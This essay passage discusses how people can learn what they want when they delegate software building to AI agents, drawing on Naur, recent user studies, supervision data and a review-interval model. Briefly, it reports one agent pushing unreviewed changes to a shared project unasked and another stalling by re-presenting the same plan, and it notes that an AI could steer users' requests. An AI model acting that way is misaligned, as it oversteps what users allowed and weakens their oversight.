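Researchers could check predictions across a group by adding a step to the convergence test. Before the owners saw their different first pages, the AI would write down and seal its predictions of what each page would lead them to want. If the owners' later requests matched, that would be good evidence that the AI understands how its choices affect people. But an AI that can predict this could also choose pages to steer owners toward particular requests. The test also needs many people facing much the same choice, so it wouldn't work for a town deciding whether to build one of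 Rittel and Webber's motorways, which has no comparison group.

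## How should work be delegated while the goal is still being found?

An agent can build a booking page overnight, so the clinic owner can react to a real page much sooner than if she had hired a programmer, and she loses little by throwing it away. That should help her find out what she wants. But a programmer writing the cancellation rule has to enter how many hours' notice patients must give, and might phone her to ask. If an agent enters 24 without asking, she may not notice for weeks that there was a choice.

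When people delegate implementation to AI, they can therefore learn what they want more easily by reacting to results, but it becomes harder to learn it by making the choices that come up during the work. The second effect is less obvious, and the best-known account of it long predates coding agents.

### Naur on what programmers learn by building

Naur (1985), in *Programming as Theory Building*, argued that the main product of programming is the programmers' knowledge, and that the code and documents are secondary. He called this knowledge a *theory*, in the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's sense. People who have a theory of something can do it, and can also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it. Programmers with the theory of a program can say what each part corresponds to in the world, why it is the way it is, and how best to fit in a new demand.

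One of his examples is a compiler that a second group of programmers wanted to extend to a slightly larger language. They had the full documentation and the advice of the group that had written the compiler. Several times they proposed additions that would have ruined the design, because they overlooked facilities that the documentation discussed at length. The first group saw the problem instantly and suggested simple alternatives. Other programmers later took over the extended compiler without that help. After about ten years the original structure was still visible, but their additions had made it useless.

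Naur concluded that no document can convey a program's theory, and that a program "dies" when the team that has its theory breaks up. The compiler case shows only that good documentation wasn't enough for two groups. Claude's translation of Bun shows that an old program and its tests can convey a great deal, although a translation doesn't require anyone to judge how a new demand should fit into the program.

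In Naur's account, the programmers hold the theory of a program, so a client who hires one has already given up whatever she would have learned by building it herself. But the programmer learns it and can tell her. When an agent does the work, there may be nobody to ask. People who used to write their own software, like the teacher with the exam-grading system, lose that knowledge directly. Naur observed, though, that people also get ideas for other things a program should do by using it.

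*From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (Storey, 2026) applies Naur's argument to AI. Storey describes a student team whose progress stopped in the eighth week of a course because simple changes kept breaking things. The students blamed messy code, but none of them could explain why they had made certain design decisions. Storey calls a team's loss of shared understanding *cognitive debt*, and the lack of a written record of goals, constraints and reasons *intent debt*.

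Storey also argues that developers normally correct their understanding of the problem as they work on the solution, and that this stops when AI builds the solution. If that is right, delegation could leave people knowing less about what they want as well as about their code. The student team is weak evidence for this, since students in a hurry forgot the reasons for their decisions long before AI could write programs.

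### What people understand after delegating

Several recent experiments have tested people after an AI system wrote code for them. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 developers to complete two tasks with a programming library they had never used, and gave half of them an AI assistant. On a quiz afterwards, the assisted group averaged 50 percent and the others 67 percent, according to Anthropic. The assisted group didn't finish the tasks significantly faster.

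How people used the assistant seems to have mattered a great deal. Shen and Tamkin found three patterns of use with average scores of 65 percent or more, and three with averages below 40 percent. People who handed over the coding were in the lower group. But the highest average, 86 percent, came from people who let the assistant write the code first and then worked to understand it. Each pattern had only about four people, and they chose how to work, so the keenest learners may have just asked more questions.

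In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had 54 students build a web game similar to noughts and crosses. Some used an agent that edited their code, and the rest used a chatbot that gave only short, generic snippets. The agent's users met more of the requirements but did much worse on questions about their own code. When they then had to add features without the agent, they did about as well as the others, apparently because they started from better code. Some said they had no desire to review the agent's changes because they could preview the game.

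In an experiment by Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (*The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, 2026), using AI to write a program made people only slightly worse at finding its faults. Each of 35 participants wrote one short program by hand and another with an AI chat tool, then looked for faults that the researchers had planted in both. They found 88.5 percent of the faults in the handwritten program, 80 percent in the one written with AI, and 66.9 percent in a program they had never seen. Using the AI saved them about ten minutes of programming and added half a minute to the search for faults.

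Developers' results also don't always match their understanding. Qiao, Haque and Hundhausen (2026), in *Beyond the Prompt*, observed ten experienced developers using an agent on unfamiliar software. One passed most of the tests but couldn't explain the solution, while another explained it well but passed few.

All four studies measured whether people understood code. The researchers supplied the requirements, so the participants had no goals of their own to discover. The clinic owner could fail every question about her page's code and still know what she wants from it. The teacher discovered what her students' report needed even though an assistant wrote her grading system. So it remains untested whether delegation makes people worse at finding their goals.

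Researchers could directly test whether building a program teaches people about their goals. They would ask people with their own projects to list every rule they want the finished program to follow, before and after a first version exists. Some would write that version themselves and others would delegate it. If building does teach people about their goals, those who wrote their own version should add more rules than those who delegated, and should still want those rules after a month of use.

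### How users supervise agents

As people get used to agents, they approve actions less often but interrupt more. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers Claude Code use from late 2025 to early 2026. People who had used it for fewer than 50 sessions let it run without approving its actions in about 20 percent of sessions, compared with over 40 percent for those with around 750 sessions. Interruptions rose from 5 percent of turns among new users to about 9 percent among experienced ones.

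Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action to watching and stepping in when necessary. That is plausible, but experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks. Most turns are too short to need much supervision; the median is about 45 seconds. The longest one in a thousand turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October and January, and agents have become more capable since.

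Claude Code also stopped on its own to ask for clarification. It did so more often than people interrupted it, and more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Its most common reason for stopping was to offer a choice between approaches, which accounted for 35 percent of stops. Another 13 percent were to clarify a vague request. In the SWE-chat logs, however, interruptions were more common than requests for clarification, so the balance may depend on the users and how researchers count.

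Only 5 percent of users' interruptions were to change the requirements. People interrupted 5 to 9 percent of turns, so they did this in roughly one turn in 200 to 400. Like pushback, interruptions are a poor measure of how often people discover what they want, because people can ask for something new after the agent has finished and can't interrupt over a choice they haven't noticed. Claude classified the reasons for interrupting, and Anthropic couldn't inspect the conversations to check its classifications.

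### How often should someone look?

An illustrative calculation, not taken from any study, shows what the answer depends on. Suppose an agent works in steps, such as adding a calendar or a confirmation email. Each step has a small chance *q* of containing a choice the owner would reject on sight. A review takes her *r* minutes, and each step the agent has to redo adds *w* minutes.

If she reviews the work every *k* steps, reviewing costs *r/k* per step. When she finds a fault, the agent has to redo the faulty step and everything built on it. A fault in the first step spoils all *k* steps and a fault in the last spoils one, so the average is (*k* + 1)/2. The total cost per step is therefore about

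r/k + qw(k + 1)/2

Longer runs make the first part smaller and the second part larger. The total is lowest when

k = √(2r/(qw))

Suppose a review takes 10 minutes and one step in 20 contains a fault. If redoing a step takes 4 minutes, she should review the work every 10 steps (√(20/0.2) = 10). If it takes 400 minutes, perhaps because her receptionist has to phone patients and rebook them, she should review every step.

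| Steps between reviews | Cost per step if redoing one costs 4 minutes | Cost per step if redoing one costs 400 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.2 minutes | 30 minutes |
| 5 | 2.6 minutes | 62 minutes |
| 10 | 2.1 minutes | 111 minutes |
| 20 | 2.6 minutes | 210.5 minutes |

When rework is quick, the exact interval hardly matters, since reviewing twice as often as she should, or half as often, adds only half a minute per step. When rework is slow, waiting too long to review is a serious mistake. The formula slightly overstates the time long runs take because it counts some steps twice when a run has more than one fault. With an exact count, the best interval when rework is quick is 12 steps instead of 10.

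Because of the square root, a large improvement in agents justifies a smaller change in supervision. If an agent makes a quarter as many objectionable choices, she should let it run only twice as long between reviews. Reviews take longer when there is more to look at, but this doesn't change the best interval if each extra step adds the same amount of time, because she spends that time on every step however often she reviews. If long reviews make her careless, though, she should review more often.

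If nobody can undo a step, *w* is very large and the best *k* falls below one. She then needs to see the step before it happens, because even a review immediately afterward would come too late.

The model assumes that later steps depend on the faulty one. Blocking Sundays takes one small change no matter how many features the agent has added, so there is little reason to check for it early. But a decision about how the page stores appointments affects almost everything after it. Reviews should therefore come early for choices that much of the later work depends on, and can wait for the others.

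The more serious failure is that *q* covers only what the owner would reject on sight. She could inspect the page after every step and still approve a rule that lets patients cancel a ten o'clock appointment at nine. More frequent reviews wouldn't help, because she won't see the problem until the cancelled slots stay empty. The model also assumes her standards are fixed, but a review may lead her to want something new.

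### Disposable prototypes and contrasting versions

Of the practices that might fill these gaps, prototypes have the best evidence, which comes from TRW's system, the student teams in Los Angeles and MacCormack's surveys. The owner still has to spend time trying the prototypes, even if an agent can build them with little effort. She would learn more by working through a difficult Monday on the page, with invented patients who cancel late and book twice, than by just looking at the calendar.

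Someone who has asked an agent for 30 small corrections to a prototype may keep a poor design to avoid losing them. She could instead keep a list of what she learned and have the agent start again from that. Naur similarly thought that programmers who inherited a program whose authors had gone would usually do better to discard the code and solve the problem afresh, at no higher cost. Agents have since made rebuilding much cheaper, though an agent's second version won't by itself give anyone the understanding that Naur called the theory of the program.

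Asking for several contrasting versions should make people less likely to fixate on the first. *Mylar* (2026) cites research in which people who worked on alternatives in parallel explored more widely and criticised designs more sharply. It also warns that design tools based on language models can narrow many possibilities to a single solution, hiding alternatives that might suit the user better.

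The evidence that AI-made alternatives help people find their goals is thinner. All ten participants in a study of the design tool *StoryEnsemble* (2025) agreed that generating ideas quickly with AI was useful for exploring. That shows they liked working this way, but not that they ended up with a design they would still want later. *Rethinking the UI of GenUI* (2026) starts from the hypothesis that designers will iterate better if AI gives them many rough screens before any polished one. People are also less likely to mistake rough screens for a finished product.

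The clinic's owner would learn more from seeing three ways of getting an appointment than from seeing three colour schemes. The three could be a calendar of fixed slots, a form that asks the receptionist to phone back, and a page that shows the current wait for a walk-in hour. The agent would still be choosing the three, so she should also ask somebody else, such as the receptionist, to suggest one.

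### A record of choices nobody asked for

An agent can tell the owner which choices it made for her. In the web-game experiment, for example, Balepur and colleagues found that the agent had styled one student's board without being asked. Storey recommends recording each decision at the time, along with the reasons and the rejected alternatives, because recovering them later can be impossible.

Kasibatla, Pierce and colleagues (2026), in *Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia*, tested a tool built around such a record. A programmer using Aporia answers yes-or-no questions about a planned feature, such as whether authors should be able to see who reviewed their papers. The tool saves each answer in an editable list and writes tests to check that the code matches it. Fourteen programmers each used Aporia for one task and Claude Code for another, with the same AI model behind both. They had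 25 minutes per task to add a feature to a system for managing academic conferences.

Nine of the 14 participants said Aporia raised considerations they hadn't thought of. Afterwards, without looking at the code, the participants described the rules their program followed. When they had used Aporia, 4.7 percent of the rules they described contradicted the code, compared with 12.1 percent when they had used Claude Code. They also left out an average of 1.7 of the program's rules with Aporia and 2.6 with Claude Code, but that difference could be due to chance.

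This study comes closer than the other experiments to testing knowledge of goals, because the tasks were deliberately open and participants had to decide who should see what, though only for an imaginary conference. Aporia combined the record with questions and tests, so the study can't show how much the record contributed. The record also consisted mostly of answers people had given. A list of choices the agent made without asking might be less effective, because nobody has to read it.

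Seven participants voiced doubts about their design only when they had to describe in the survey what they had built with Claude Code. While describing the rules from memory, one realised that the plan they had approved didn't deal with all the different stages of a paper, and regretted approving it so casually.

The clinic owner could do the same in five minutes. Before looking at the agent's list, she would say what she thinks the page does when a patient cancels late, books twice or arrives without an appointment. Then she would compare her answers with it. Where they differ, either the agent misunderstood her or she had never considered the question.

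The list has to be short, or she won't read it. It should include the notice period that the agent assumed, but not the name of a database column. For larger projects, Storey's *Cognitive Tours* (2026) presents a prototype in which people prepare guided paths through users' needs, design decisions, code, tests and open questions. Storey deliberately leaves it to people to select and explain what goes into a tour, since an explanation that an agent writes and nobody reads wouldn't improve anyone's understanding.

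### Approval before irreversible steps

Asking for approval of everything quickly becomes a nuisance. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) reports a complaint about an agent that kept presenting versions of the same plan each time its user told it to continue. Another agent did the opposite and sent some small changes to the shared copy of the project as soon as it finished them, although the user hadn't reviewed them or asked it to send them.

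Requiring approval only for irreversible steps would be much less of a burden. In Anthropic's sample of nearly a million actions by agents, only 0.8 percent appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer, so people would have to approve one action in every 125. Anthropic advises governments against requiring people to approve every action, because this creates friction without necessarily making anyone safer. The company sells agents and would benefit from lighter rules, but the review calculation supports the same advice wherever mistakes are easy to correct.

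The figures describe how people use agents and don't show that approval prevents harm. An agent must also recognise which steps are irreversible, and that can depend on facts outside the software. For example, if an agent puts the wrong opening hours on the clinic's page, it can easily correct them, but a patient may already have taken a morning off work for an appointment that doesn't exist.

The owner and the agent could divide the choices like this:

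| Choice | When she would notice a mistake | Cost of correcting it | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour of the button | At once | Almost nothing | Choose |
| Opening days | At once | Low until patients book | Choose, list it, and show her before the page opens |
| Notice for cancellations | After weeks of use | Low, but patients must hear about the change | Choose, list it as an assumption, and try it out |
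| How the page stores appointments | Perhaps months later | High | Explain the consequences and ask early |
| Emailing every patient about the page | Too late | Impossible to undo | Wait for approval |

### Trial use before wide release

Of these practices, only a trial can show the owner an empty slot at ten o'clock. She could open the page to one practitioner's patients for a month and keep the phone line for everyone else. The receptionist could note each time a patient phoned because the page hadn't done what they needed. Storey lists customer incidents among the ways teams find out that a system no longer does what people believe it should. A trial should make those incidents happen earlier and affect fewer patients.

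The trial will mostly reveal common problems. Suppose it handles 100 bookings. If one booking in 50 leads to a late cancellation, the chance of seeing at least one is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87 percent. If one in 500 is for a patient who needs an interpreter, the chance of seeing that case is only about 18 percent. Finding it reliably would take more than a year at that rate, so she is better off asking the agent and her staff to think of rare cases.

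A trial can also shape what she wants. After a month of requiring 24 hours' notice, she may find the rule natural mainly because she is used to it. She could try a 48-hour rule with a second practitioner's patients during the same month, which would take the agent almost no work to set up. She could then choose between two rules she had seen in use, though with so few cancellations under each, a difference in empty slots could easily be luck.
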